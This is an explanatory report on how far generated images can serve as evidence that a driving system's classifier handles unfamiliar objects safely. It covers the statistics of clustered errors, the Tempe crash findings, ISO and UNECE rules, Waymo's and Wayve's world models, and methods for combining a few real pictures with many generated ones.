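| 40 | 25 | 1,000 | 122 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 455 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Using ten times as many pictures of the same 20 categories adds almost nothing to the total, which cannot exceed 67 however many pictures are used. Doubling the number of categories nearly doubles the total without any extra pictures. This matters particularly for generated tests, because a generator makes it very easy to produce another 10,000 pictures of tandems but no easier to think of another category.

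A ρ of 0.3 is realistic. Bitterwolf and colleagues' results for each NINCO category imply roughly that value for a vision transformer with softmax confidence, and about 0.4 with the Mahalanobis detector. At 0.3, NINCO's 5,879 pictures give about as much information as 210 independent ones. Fi-ImageNet-1k has 655 pictures, but they come from 522 categories, so they give about as much information as 600 independent ones.

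If a classifier makes confident errors on 30% of 1,000 independent pictures, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way. If clustering reduces the effective number of pictures to 64, the margin is about 11 points. A developer who ignores the clustering would report the smaller margin and could easily approve a classifier whose true rate is 40%.

Even a perfect result on 20 categories would also leave open the possibility that the classifier fails on many others. Suppose that, within any category, it makes confident errors on either every picture or none. If it failed on 14% of all the categories it might meet, a random sample of 20 would still miss all of those about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰). A perfect result therefore can't rule out a failure rate of about 14% with the usual 95% confidence, and testing 50,000 pictures per category instead of 50 wouldn't change that.

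### Has the classifier really never seen it?

All of this assumes that the test categories are unseen, which is becoming hard to establish. Many classifiers now start from a network trained on a much larger collection and are then trained on the final labels. Even if "tandem" is not one of those labels, the earlier training may have included thousands of images of tandems. Krumpl and colleagues warn that such exposure can inflate detection results.

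Pretraining can help. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis detector on NINCO, and its average FPR95 was 27.5% with pretraining on ImageNet's larger set of categories and 60.0% without it. To find out whether the improvement came from earlier exposure to the same objects, they separated the NINCO categories that appear in the larger set from those that don't. Pretraining didn't help noticeably more with the ones that do, so better features in general seem a more likely explanation.

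The fur seals also suggest that including a category in pretraining doesn't guarantee that the final classifier will flag it as new. A vision transformer that still had all of the larger set's labels correctly classified 92% of the fur seals. The pretrained one with only the usual 1,000 labels accepted 98% of them as familiar, mostly confusing them with sea lions.

Bitterwolf and colleagues could make their comparison because the larger ImageNet set is labelled. The best ordinary classifier on Fi-ImageNet-1k was built on DINOv3, which was trained on about 1.7 billion unlabelled pictures. To show that tandems are an unseen category for this classifier, we would have to confirm that none of those pictures shows a tandem, and some almost certainly do. ICONIC-444's photographs are new, but the web pictures used to train networks already include almonds and wheat.

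A text-prompted generator makes this harder to avoid, because it also learned from pictures on the web. The objects it draws well are mostly those with many pictures online, which a web-trained classifier has probably seen too. A prompt can describe a new object as a combination of familiar parts, such as a bicycle with three saddles, but somebody still has to think of that combination.

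## What do safety standards and developers accept from generated tests today?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had developed the car's software, which had labels for pedestrians and bicyclists. But its designers had made no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk, let alone with a bicycle beside them. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists the labels that the software gave her as the car approached at about 44 miles per hour:

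| Seconds before impact | Label | Where the software expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Other | Nowhere (standing still) |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
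| 1.5 | Other | Nowhere, but partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and it used its wrong labels to predict her movement. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. Each time the label changed, it also left her earlier positions out of its predictions, although they were the best evidence that she was crossing.

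The label "other" meant an unknown object, like the "unknown" label in Bendale and Boult's OpenMax. The software used "other" several times, and a test that counted confident errors would have scored each use as a success. But the software treated every "other" object as stationary, so the cautious label was about as dangerous as the wrong ones. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this danger.

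The timeline gives the labels but not how confident the system was in them, and most of them came from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. So the Tempe crash is not a documented case of an image classifier making a confident error. The labels kept changing, which suggests that none of them fitted her well.

The NTSB's speeds imply that the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the crash, and it could have stopped in about 42 metres within the software's own braking limits. The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car could no longer stop in time. It then delayed braking for another second, by design, because Uber was worried about false alarms. If a detector flags too many familiar objects as strange, engineers will likewise be tempted to make the car ignore it.

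The NTSB named the safety operator, who was looking at her phone, as the probable cause of the crash, rather than the classifier. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, and weak state oversight among the contributing factors. Uber later made two software changes, neither of which requires the car to recognise a person pushing a bicycle. The software keeps an object's tracking history when its label changes, and it brakes as hard as permitted even when it can't avoid a collision.

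### Hazards without a fault

The car reported no sensor or system failures on that trip. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, is an international standard for hazards that arise when nothing breaks but the design isn't good enough. ISO (2022) calls the cause a "functional insufficiency", which can be a gap in the specification or poor performance. The Tempe software had both, since its specification left out people crossing mid-block and its labels were wrong.

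The standard deals with known and unknown scenarios in separate clauses. For known scenarios, engineers check the sensing, the planning and the controls, and then the whole system together. They can't do this for unknown scenarios, so under that clause they evaluate the remaining risk. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from the vehicle-testing standards organisation ASAM, describes the goal as proof that the vehicle behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet further unsafe ones.

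A generator can help with part of this. If a developer generates an image of a tandem at dusk and the classifier labels it a car, the developer has found a previously unknown hazard and can fix it and test the fix. The remaining risk is much harder to estimate this way. Suppose a team finds 40 objects that the car handles dangerously and fixes how it handles all of them. The total could be 45 or 4,000, and the ones not yet found could be everyday objects or things that no car will ever meet. What matters under the standard is how likely a vehicle is to encounter them, which depends on real roads and not on the generator's output.

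ISO (2022) also includes a clause on what to monitor in operation after release and how to resolve the problems that appear. Approval under the standard therefore doesn't assume that testing has found every problem.

### What the AI specification adds

ISO 21448 applies to the vehicle's functions in general. In December 2024, ISO published a companion for components that use AI, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full standard. It describes properties of AI systems that a company can use to argue that the risk is not unreasonable. It focuses mainly on machine learning but doesn't go into the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, so it is unlikely to set a pass mark for confident errors on unfamiliar objects.

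It does have a clause on data, and ISO's August 2024 draft also has a section on choosing metrics and setting thresholds. A developer following this approach would have to state which measure matters for the tandem, perhaps the confident-error rate, what level is acceptable, and why the test data are good enough to show that the classifier meets it. Those data could include generated pictures, but the developer would have to justify using them.

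*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, follows an example machine-learned object detector through the phases of its development. It builds an assurance argument for the detector, which is a structured case that links safety claims to evidence. A second part of the specification, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, was to contain general requirements, but ISO abandoned the proposal for it in March 2026.

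If a company gives its classifier a "quality management" rating, nobody may ever check how it treats a novel object such as a tandem. Engineers have traditionally given this rating to components that they don't consider safety-relevant, and left them out of rigorous safety analysis. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, argue that such components can still contribute to hazards once they contain AI.

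### The UN rules in late 2026

ISO documents are voluntary, but governments decide which vehicles may go on sale. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, countries approved identical requirements in two votes because two treaties cover different groups of countries.

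Under the older 1958 treaty, the rules were not yet in force at the start of December 2026. The treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object, after which the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do. CTV News reports 62 members, so blocking the regulation would take 13 objections. That looks unlikely, since the members who voted in June were unanimous.

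The other treaty, from 1998, includes the United States, Canada and China, and its rules don't bind manufacturers directly. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency, explains that each country is expected to start a process for adopting some or all of the text into its own law. A country that decides it can't must explain why in writing.

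According to session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a documented argument that the vehicle is safe) and monitoring on the road than on pass/fail criteria. So a manufacturer has to persuade an authority that its vehicle can deal with unfamiliar objects, rather than pass a standard set of tests with such objects.

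The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. This is a demanding standard for novel objects, because a person who has never seen an elephant on a road still knows to stop for one. In the Tempe crash, the NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to react.

### When a simulation counts as evidence

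UNECE's *ADS* (2026) summarises the version of the rules for the 1998 treaty, which requires manufacturers to test in simulation, on a test track and on real roads. UN News (2026) adds that test environments, including virtual ones, must meet "strict credibility criteria". Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of an earlier draft, also describes the credibility of testing as a major part of the rules.

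A *credibility assessment* is a check of whether a simulation is good enough to support a particular conclusion. Assessments of driving simulators usually cover what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real-world measurements, whether its code and data are sound, whether its operators are properly trained, and whether it suits the purpose. An authority could accept a simulator for testing how a car follows traffic but reject it for testing how the car responds to strange objects.

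Accuracy is the hardest of these to show for a generated tandem. With a conventional simulator, engineers can compare the simulated braking distance with a measured one and check the tyre model separately from the camera model. A diffusion model has no such separate parts to check. Engineers can compare the classifier's answers on generated and real tandems, but they can't do this for an object that nobody has photographed.

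In 2026, UNECE was still writing guidance on how to apply the UN rules. Its *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* includes advice on judging the credibility of simulations. Its *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says to expect restructuring and refinement before a meeting in September.

In the European Union, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles that operate in a set area, on a set route or in a car park. Its "critical scenarios" include unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability, which would cover many novel objects. Manufacturers must document that their system is free of unreasonable risk, meaning a higher risk than with a human driver in a comparable service. The regulation sets criteria for judging the manufacturer's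 results, particularly those from virtual tools. The manufacturer's documentation is required in addition to the regulation's performance requirements and tests.

The UN's existing rule on driver assistance follows the same pattern. In the EUR-Lex version, one annex specifies physical tests and another gives principles for assessing virtual ones.

None of these rules accepts generated evidence alone as proof that a vehicle is safe. But a rule that requires three kinds of test overall may not require all three for each hazard. A manufacturer could presumably use road driving to show how its car handles traffic, a test track to show how it brakes, and generated scenes to show how it responds to elephants. The generated scenes would then be the only direct evidence about elephants, and whether that evidence was accepted would depend on how strictly the authority judged its credibility.

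Medical regulation deals with this problem more explicitly. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's 2023 guidance on computer models in medical device submissions, the evidence for a model should be stronger the more a decision relies on it and the more harm a wrong decision could do. By that reasoning, the elephant scenes need stronger evidence than the simulated traffic, because no other test backs them up and a mistake could kill someone. The guidance applies to models built on physical or biological principles and excludes those that learn purely from data, so it wouldn't cover an image generator.

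### Elephants, tumbleweeds and a dinosaur costume

Developers have good reason to want generated scenes. Waabi's *Mixed Reality Testing Pushes the Boundaries of AV Safety* says that test tracks typically have very few objects, while real traffic includes many kinds of animals and debris. This is hard to dispute, even though Waabi develops self-driving trucks and is promoting its own alternative to ordinary track testing.

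Driving on roads is also a slow way to find rare objects. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in the United States, says its cars have driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. A kind of encounter that has never happened in 200 million miles could still happen as often as once every 67 million miles (at 95% confidence), or about three times in the next 200 million.

Waymo generates test scenes with the Waymo World Model, which it announced in February 2026. A *world model* of this type generates a scene that changes in response to the car's movements, so it can test what the car does as well as what it detects. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general-purpose model that Google DeepMind trained on a huge collection of videos. Engineers can describe a scene in words, change the road layout, or replay a recorded drive with the car taking a different route.

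The company's examples include an elephant, a lion, a Texas longhorn, a tumbleweed the size of a car, a tornado, a flooded street with furniture floating in it, and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex. The car's list of categories probably has no correct label for the elephant. The person in the costume is still a pedestrian, but the car may fail to recognise one in an unfamiliar form, as happened in Tempe.

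The model produces lidar data as well as camera pictures, because a driving system like Waymo's needs both, but generating lidar data adds another source of error. Genie 3 learned what elephants look like from ordinary video, and Waymo trained it further to turn such knowledge into lidar measurements. If Waymo's cars have never encountered an elephant, the company has no recording of its own to check the result against. The model can also convert dashcam footage into a simulation, which Waymo says gives the most realism. A video of a real tandem would at least ensure that the tandem looked right in the camera images, although the model would still have to generate the lidar data.

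Waymo calls the result "a more rigorous safety benchmark", but its announcement gives no figures comparing the car's behaviour in generated scenes with its behaviour in real ones. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the announcement how accurate the scenes are.

Wayve, a British developer, makes similar tools. *GAIA-2* (2025) describes a model that generates common and rare driving scenes from several camera angles. Its inputs can include internal features from Wayve's driving model. These features give engineers more control, but they could make a test less independent, because a scene built from them might leave out whatever the driving model fails to detect.

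Wayve claims that simulated tests with its newer GAIA-3 agree with real driving. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that results from simulated tests closely mirrored those from the road in early studies. EVMagz, another trade publication, reports only that simulated performance aligned "more closely" with real results in internal tests, which means that the agreement improved but not necessarily that it is good.

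Outsiders would need to know what Wayve compared. Close agreement across ordinary traffic wouldn't show that GAIA-3 is accurate for a tandem bicycle or a fallen wardrobe, because such rare objects would barely affect the average. As with Loiseau and colleagues' street scenes, outsiders would also need to know whether the tests agreed on how different versions of the software ranked or on how often each version failed.

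Both publications also report that GAIA-3 cut the rejection rate for synthetic tests about fivefold. That should save engineers a lot of work and probably means fewer scenes have obvious faults. But the rejection rate depends on which faults the checks can catch, and the automated validators that Riccio and Tonella tried missed all the bad pizza pictures.

*The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for evaluating a world model for safety-critical use. Wayve is working with the University of Warwick on DriveSafeSim, a project examining whether models such as GAIA-3 are suitable for formal safety evaluation.

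## What validation would justify using a probe in a safety decision?

The answer depends on what the developer plans to do with the result. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish between finding a failure, finding the likeliest failure and estimating how probable failure is. They connect only the estimate with acceptance and certification. An extrapolation probe finds failures, but developers may want to use its pictures for more than that. Here are four uses, from least to most demanding:

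| Use | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|
| Finding a failure to investigate | One photograph of a real object that causes the same error |
| Ranking classifiers | The same order on real and generated pictures, for classifiers as similar as those on the shortlist |
| Estimating a confident-error rate | Matched comparisons on many categories, with differences small enough to predict a new one |
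| Arguing that dangerous errors are rare | Enough real trials to put a limit on the rate |

Suppose a probe finds a generated image of a tandem that the classifier labels a car with high confidence. The developer can borrow a tandem and photograph it from the same angle in similar light. If the classifier labels the photograph a car too, the fault is real and worth fixing, however unrealistic the generator's other pictures are. If it doesn't, the developer has spent only an afternoon on the check. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems* (2024) warns that search methods tend to converge on a single failure, so it makes sense to repeat the search from several starting points before taking photographs.

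Ranking models needs more evidence, because a generator can get the order right for one group of models and wrong for another. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (Zhi, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared real and generated drone pictures in two tests. In one, four systems looked for debris on roads in 76 real pictures and 200 that an image generator had made from drone footage. All four scored lower on the generated pictures, but the same system came first on both sets. Zhi and colleagues resampled the pictures at random 10,000 times to see which differences could be due to chance, and found no pair of systems that clearly swapped places.

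The other test used four detectors of traffic and pedestrians, and a different generator. All four scored higher on the generated pictures this time. The top detector changed, and three of the six pairs of detectors swapped order. Some of these swaps could be due to chance, since Zhi and colleagues didn't repeat the resampling here. The generated pictures also showed different scenes from the real ones and had too few small objects. But a developer who had seen only the debris test might well have trusted the generator for traffic.

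Zhi and colleagues have a useful rule for comparing two systems on real and generated images. They count the order as preserved only if the same system does clearly better on both tests, and as unresolved if either test has no clear winner. On a shortlist of similar classifiers, many pairs will probably be unresolved, and the developer will need more real pictures to choose between them.

Ranking prototypes wrongly matters less if real tests follow. Loiseau and colleagues suggest using generated tests first, to filter out weak prototypes. A bad filter may discard a good prototype, but any dangerous one it lets through still has to pass the real tests. That protection is missing when a probe is used to estimate a rate or to argue that errors are rare, so the probe itself then needs a validation study.

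### A validation procedure

The order of these steps matters, because some of the choices are easy to bend once the results are in.

1. State the decision and the highest tolerable rate. If a fleet meets a novel object every 10,000 miles and makes a confident error on 1% of them, it makes one such error per million miles. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the car does next, so different wrong labels may need different limits.

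2. Fix the labels, thresholds, categories and number of pictures in advance. Zhi and colleagues fixed each system's version, prompt and settings before comparing results, and counted unreadable answers as finding nothing instead of leaving those pictures out. A developer who can keep adding pictures until the classifier passes, or move the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 afterwards, can get almost any result.

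3. Have people check that the pictures are valid. They should say what each picture shows without knowing the prompt or the classifier's answer. Riccio and Tonella also included a picture with an obvious answer in their survey, to catch assessors who weren't paying attention. People need to check pictures that caused no error as well. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pictures cause errors and 40 of those are malformed. The rate looks like 60 in 1,000, or 6%. If 200 of the other 900 are malformed too, it is really 60 in 760, or 7.9%.

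4. Measure the rate with random draws, and run the search separately, since it can't show how common errors are. The generator's settings should also stay the same. Maryam and colleagues set their diffusion model to follow the prompt less closely during the search (a guidance scale of 1.4) than when making the starting pictures (3.5). That is reasonable for finding errors, but such pictures would give a poor estimate of the rate at the original setting.

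5. Run matched comparisons on many categories. For each one, the developer tests the same classifier on real and generated pictures with similar angles, distances and lighting, and records both rates. Generated pictures of known objects, such as ordinary bicycles, help show how much of the difference comes from the generator.

6. Repeat the study with a second generator, preferably of a different type. If the two give very different rates for tandems, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both may have learned from similar web pictures and share the same faults.

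7. Test the probe on categories and classifiers that played no part in tuning it. A developer can adjust the prompts until generated and real rates match for 30 categories, but they may still differ for the thirty-first.

8. Retest after either model changes. A new version of the generator may draw tandems differently, and a retrained classifier may use different features to recognise bicycles.

### Predicting the rate for a new category

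Suppose a developer has done all this for 30 categories. The classifier's confident-error rate averages 12 percentage points higher on real pictures than on generated ones, and the difference has a standard deviation of 15 points across categories. The developer then generates pictures of a new category, one with no photographs, and the classifier makes confident errors on 2% of them. The simplest prediction for real objects adds the average difference of 12 points to that 2%, giving 14%.

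How far off could that be? A *prediction interval* gives a range that should contain the result for one new category. If the differences follow a bell curve, the interval extends on either side of the prediction by:

2.05 × 15 × √(1 + 1/30) ≈ 31 points

The 2.05 is the usual multiplier for 95% intervals with a sample of this size, and the 1/30 allows for error in the average. The interval runs from −17% to 45%, but a rate can't be negative, so the developer can only say that the real rate is probably between 0% and 45%. This range can't support a limit of 1%, or even show that the classifier is bad at recognising the new objects as unfamiliar.

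The developer needs an interval for a single category, but it is easy to use the *confidence interval* for the average difference across many categories by mistake. That interval is 12 points plus or minus 5.6, which would suggest a real rate between about 8% and 20%. Medical researchers have the same problem when they combine trials whose treatment effects vary. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* explains that the average and its confidence interval don't adequately describe the range of possible effects in that case.

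Testing more categories would barely narrow the prediction interval. With 300 categories instead of 30, the confidence interval shrinks to plus or minus 1.7 points, but the prediction interval only shrinks from plus or minus 31 points to just under 30, because categories still differ from one another as much. To support a 1% limit, they would have to differ less. Even if the average difference were zero and the classifier made no errors on the generated pictures, the standard deviation across categories would have to be about half a point or less.

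Some of the 15 points is measurement noise. If the developer used 50 independent photographs per category, a real rate of 20% would have a standard error of 5.7 points. *When should meta-analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* gives a formula that uses only the variation between the true differences. With the noise removed, the interval is still about plus or minus 29 points.

The formula also assumes that the differences follow a bell curve, which is doubtful because error rates can't go below zero and a generator that works for most objects may fail badly on a few. A cruder method avoids this assumption by taking the largest difference among the other 30 categories as the upper limit. If the new category is effectively a random draw from the same source as those 30, its difference has only a 1 in 31 chance of being the largest, so the limit holds with about 97% confidence.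 If the largest difference was 50 points, the developer should allow for a real rate of up to 52%.

The developer's best hope of narrowing the interval is to explain why the differences vary. They may be small for rigid objects and large for animals, or small for objects that look nothing like a known category. The developer could then use a narrower interval for each group. But a pattern can easily appear by chance among 30 categories, so the developer would need to test the grouping on new categories too.

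### What 300 trials without an error show

Suppose the developer tests the classifier on 300 independent real pictures of novel objects and finds no confident errors. If the true rate of confident errors were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and a higher rate would make it even less likely. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 1%.

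The general formula, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives for medical trials, is:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Here n is the number of trials without an error. For more than about 30 trials, 3/n is a good approximation. A limit of 1 in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 error-free trials, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000.

This is a much stronger result than the developer got from the 30 matched categories, and it doesn't use a generator. But the test is hard to pass, even for a good classifier. One with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted limit, would get through 300 trials without an error only 22% of the time, and a single error raises the upper limit to about 1.6%. The developer can avoid failing a good classifier by planning a larger test that permits a few errors, but must choose its size before starting.

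The photographs should also be independent, so ideally each would show a different category. The limit applies only to the kinds of object and situation that the photographs came from. If the developer drew them all from a furniture warehouse, the result provides little evidence about animals.

A test may also find no errors because its methods missed them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a drug trial that reports no harmful effects to ask how thorough its detection methods were. In a classifier test, a confidence threshold of 0.99 would miss an error made with 0.98 confidence, and counting only the label "car" would miss a tandem labelled "pedestrian".

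### Combining a few real pictures with many generated ones

A developer may have 200 real pictures and be able to generate thousands. Simply pooling them would let the generated ones dominate, along with any bias they have. *Prediction-powered inference* uses the real ones to correct the bias instead. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for cases such as sorting galaxies, where people label a few photographs and a computer model predicts the labels of many more. For an error rate, the calculation is:

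estimate = error rate on many generated pictures + average of (real result − generated result) over the pairs

Each result is 1 for a confident error and 0 otherwise. The second term is called the *rectifier*.

The standard guarantee assumes that the labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same source. Galaxy photographs meet this condition if people choose at random which ones to label. Generated images of tandems aren't a random sample of real tandems, so they don't meet it by themselves. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) solve a similar problem for robots by sampling real situations and building a simulated copy of each.

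A developer could do the same with tandems. The first step is to list situations as they would occur on the road, each with a place, an angle, a distance and a type of light. The generator makes a picture for every situation, and the developer stages and photographs a random selection. Here are two invented outcomes with 200 staged situations and 5,000 others:

| | Weak agreement | Strong agreement |
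|---|---|---|
| Pairs with an error on the real picture only | 24 | 6 |
| Pairs with an error on the generated picture only | 4 | 2 |
| Pairs with an error on both | 6 | 24 |
| Pairs with no error | 166 | 168 |
| Error rate on the 5,000 other generated pictures | 4% | 12% |
| Rectifier | +10 points | +2 points |
| Combined estimate, with 95% margin | 14% ± 5.0 | 14% ± 2.9 |
| Estimate from the 200 photographs alone | 15% ± 4.9 | 15% ± 4.9 |

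In both cases the method corrects the generator's bias. When agreement is weak, the margin is slightly wider than with photographs alone. When agreement is strong, the 5,000 generated pictures cut the margin by about 40%. The generator's quality therefore affects how precise the estimate is, but not whether the method is valid.

A developer can avoid the slight loss by giving the generated results less weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the predictions are biased, and that a suitable weight makes it at least as precise as an estimate from the real data alone. *PPI++* (2023) chooses the weight automatically. *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* (Byun, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) studies wholly generated samples, such as simulated survey answers. It likewise reports large gains when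 errors in the generated data help predict those in the real data.

How much real testing can this save? Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, give a formula for a closely related method that they tested on driving and walking robots. Even with unlimited simulations, the developer still needs a share of the original real trials equal to 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results:

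| Correlation between paired results | Real trials still needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 36% |
| 0.95 | 10% |

Loiseau and colleagues' correlation of 0.94 doesn't belong in this table because it compares 40 models by their average results. The formula requires the correlation between individual pairs of pictures for one classifier, which could be far lower. A generator might rank 40 models correctly without helping to predict which photographs of tandems will fool one of them.

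Badithela and colleagues measured how much real-world testing simulation could replace for a robot arm. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a computer model of each from a single photograph. One control program had learned only to pick up a tomato and put it on a plate, so nearly every object was new to it. Its real and simulated scores correlated at 0.72. With 60 objects tested both ways and 700 simulated ones, the interval for its average score was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real trials alone. They estimate that matching that precision without simulation would have taken over 25% more trials on the real robot.

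Another program, trained on seven objects, had a correlation of 0.59 when the robot was tested from four starting positions. Without the hardest position, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the simulations no longer helped, even though the robot, program and simulator were the same. So a developer who validates a probe on tandems in daylight can't assume that the agreement also holds at dusk.

Badithela and colleagues also raised the correlation without more real trials by running each simulation from 20 slightly different positions and averaging the results. The equivalent for a probe would be to generate several pictures of each situation and average the error rates, so that one odd picture matters less.

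These methods are least useful for the most demanding claim, that errors are rare. If a developer tests 50 pairs and the real and generated results agree every time, the differences don't vary. The simplest formula for the margin uses that variation, so it gives a margin of zero, as if the rectifier were known exactly. But by the 3/n rule, up to 6% of situations could still cause an error on the real picture only. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the simple interval works as the samples become large, and also provide versions for small samples. Badithela and colleagues use an interval that is valid for any number of trials.

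No formula can replace the missing real data. Without further assumptions, the real error rate could be as high as the generated rate plus the share of situations in which only the real picture causes an error. Showing that this share is below 1% takes about 300 pairs of real and generated pictures with no such case. If none of those 300 real pictures caused an error, they would support a 1% limit on the real error rate without the generator. Luo and colleagues say that their method is only one part of validation, and that rare extreme outcomes and known types of failure need separate work.

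### Setting a threshold with 15 real pictures

*Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Lotan and colleagues, 2025) uses generated pictures to set a threshold rather than to estimate a rate. It builds on *conformal prediction*, which gives each picture a set of possible labels and guarantees that the set contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Conformal prediction scores how poorly the correct label fits each picture in a real sample and uses those scores to set a cut-off. For a new picture, it then includes every label that scores below the cut-off. With fewer than 19 real pictures, it can guarantee 95% only by including every label every time.

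Bashari and colleagues use generated pictures to set the cut-off, but limit how far it can move using the ranked scores of the real pictures. Their main test used 15 real photographs from 30 ImageNet categories, 1,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion and a target of 95%. With these numbers, the cut-off can never fall below the highest of the 15 real scores. A new real picture has a 1 in 16 chance of scoring higher than all 15, so the set of labels the method returns contains the correct one at least 93.75% of the time. This holds however bad the generated pictures are, provided the new picture and the 15 real ones are exchangeable.

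In the experiment, using only the 15 real pictures gave useless sets that contained all 30 labels. Treating the generated pictures as real gave smaller sets, but for some categories they contained the correct label less often than intended. The combined method stayed within its guaranteed range and still gave informative sets.

The guarantee doesn't apply directly to tandems, because a set of known labels can't contain the correct label. But a developer could adapt the idea by using the classifier's confidence as the score. With 15 real tandems and 1,000 generated ones, the method would choose a confidence threshold at least as high as the most confident answer on the 15 real tandems. On average, at most 1 in 16 new real tandems would get a confidence above that threshold. But if one of the 15 got a confidence of 0.998, the system would have to treat every answer below 0.998 as doubtful,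 including most of its correct ones.

To guarantee that at most 1% of new tandems exceed the threshold, the developer also needs at least 99 pictures of real tandems, and no number of generated pictures can replace them. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over many possible samples, so an unlucky set of real pictures could give a threshold that is too low.

A developer might be able to learn from earlier categories how far to trust the generator. *Learning a Size-Weight Frontier for Synthetic-Augmented Inference* (2026) uses past tasks to decide how many generated samples to add and how much weight to give them. If each category counts as a task, a developer could learn these settings from tandems and rickshaws and apply them to mobility scooters. But the paper's guarantee assumes that past and future tasks are independent draws from the same source, which is hard to defend for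 objects nobody has thought of.

### If real novel objects are too rare or dangerous to collect

All of this validation requires real pictures, and developers turned to generators because they had none. Loiseau and colleagues point out that people rarely photograph out-of-place objects on roads unless they put them there deliberately. Waiting for 300 such encounters could take years, and some might end in crashes.

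But a team can test a classifier without a dangerous encounter by photographing objects, such as a bathtub, on a closed road. Photographing 300 different objects once each would also avoid errors clustering within categories. The team would still be choosing the objects, so outsiders should help pick them. Elephants are harder to stage, but a developer could use dashcam footage from places where elephants walk on roads.

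Held-out categories are even easier to use. If a developer trains a copy of the classifier without motorcycles, the copy can be tested on thousands of real motorcycle photographs. The developer can also generate images of motorcycles and check whether the copy's errors on them match its errors on the photographs. This is a very good test of the probe, although the copy's errors may differ from the original classifier's. Three rounds of training, each leaving out ten different categories, would give 30 matched comparisons, as long as the label list is long enough to spare them.

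Monitoring after release covers objects that nobody thought to include in staged tests. Confident errors are difficult to spot because the system treats them as ordinary answers. If 1 object in 10,000 belongs to an unseen category, a reviewer who checks 10,000 random confident answers should expect to find about one. Reviewing objects whose label changes as the car approaches, or on which the camera and lidar disagree, finds more errors, but the random sample is still needed to estimate how often errors occur.

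Monitoring also exposes the public to risk before the evidence is complete. A developer can reduce that risk by starting with a few vehicles at low speed and expanding only as the number of encounters without a dangerous error grows. The limit of 3/n falls as these encounters accumulate, although every major software update partly resets the count.

The other option is to make the decision depend less on the classifier's confidence. A car can use distance measurements from lidar or radar to brake for any solid object in its path, whatever its label. Suppose the classifier makes confident errors on 14% of novel objects, and a separate obstacle check misses 1% of novel objects. If the two fail independently, both fail on 0.14% of these objects. They may not be independent, since a low, dark object could be hard for both, so the developer has to test them together.

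An obstacle check of this kind is also easier to validate on real objects. Lidar detection depends on an object's size, shape and surface, and hardly at all on its category. A developer can vary these properties with crates, foam blocks and sheets of plastic, and a crate can stand in for many objects that nobody has thought of.
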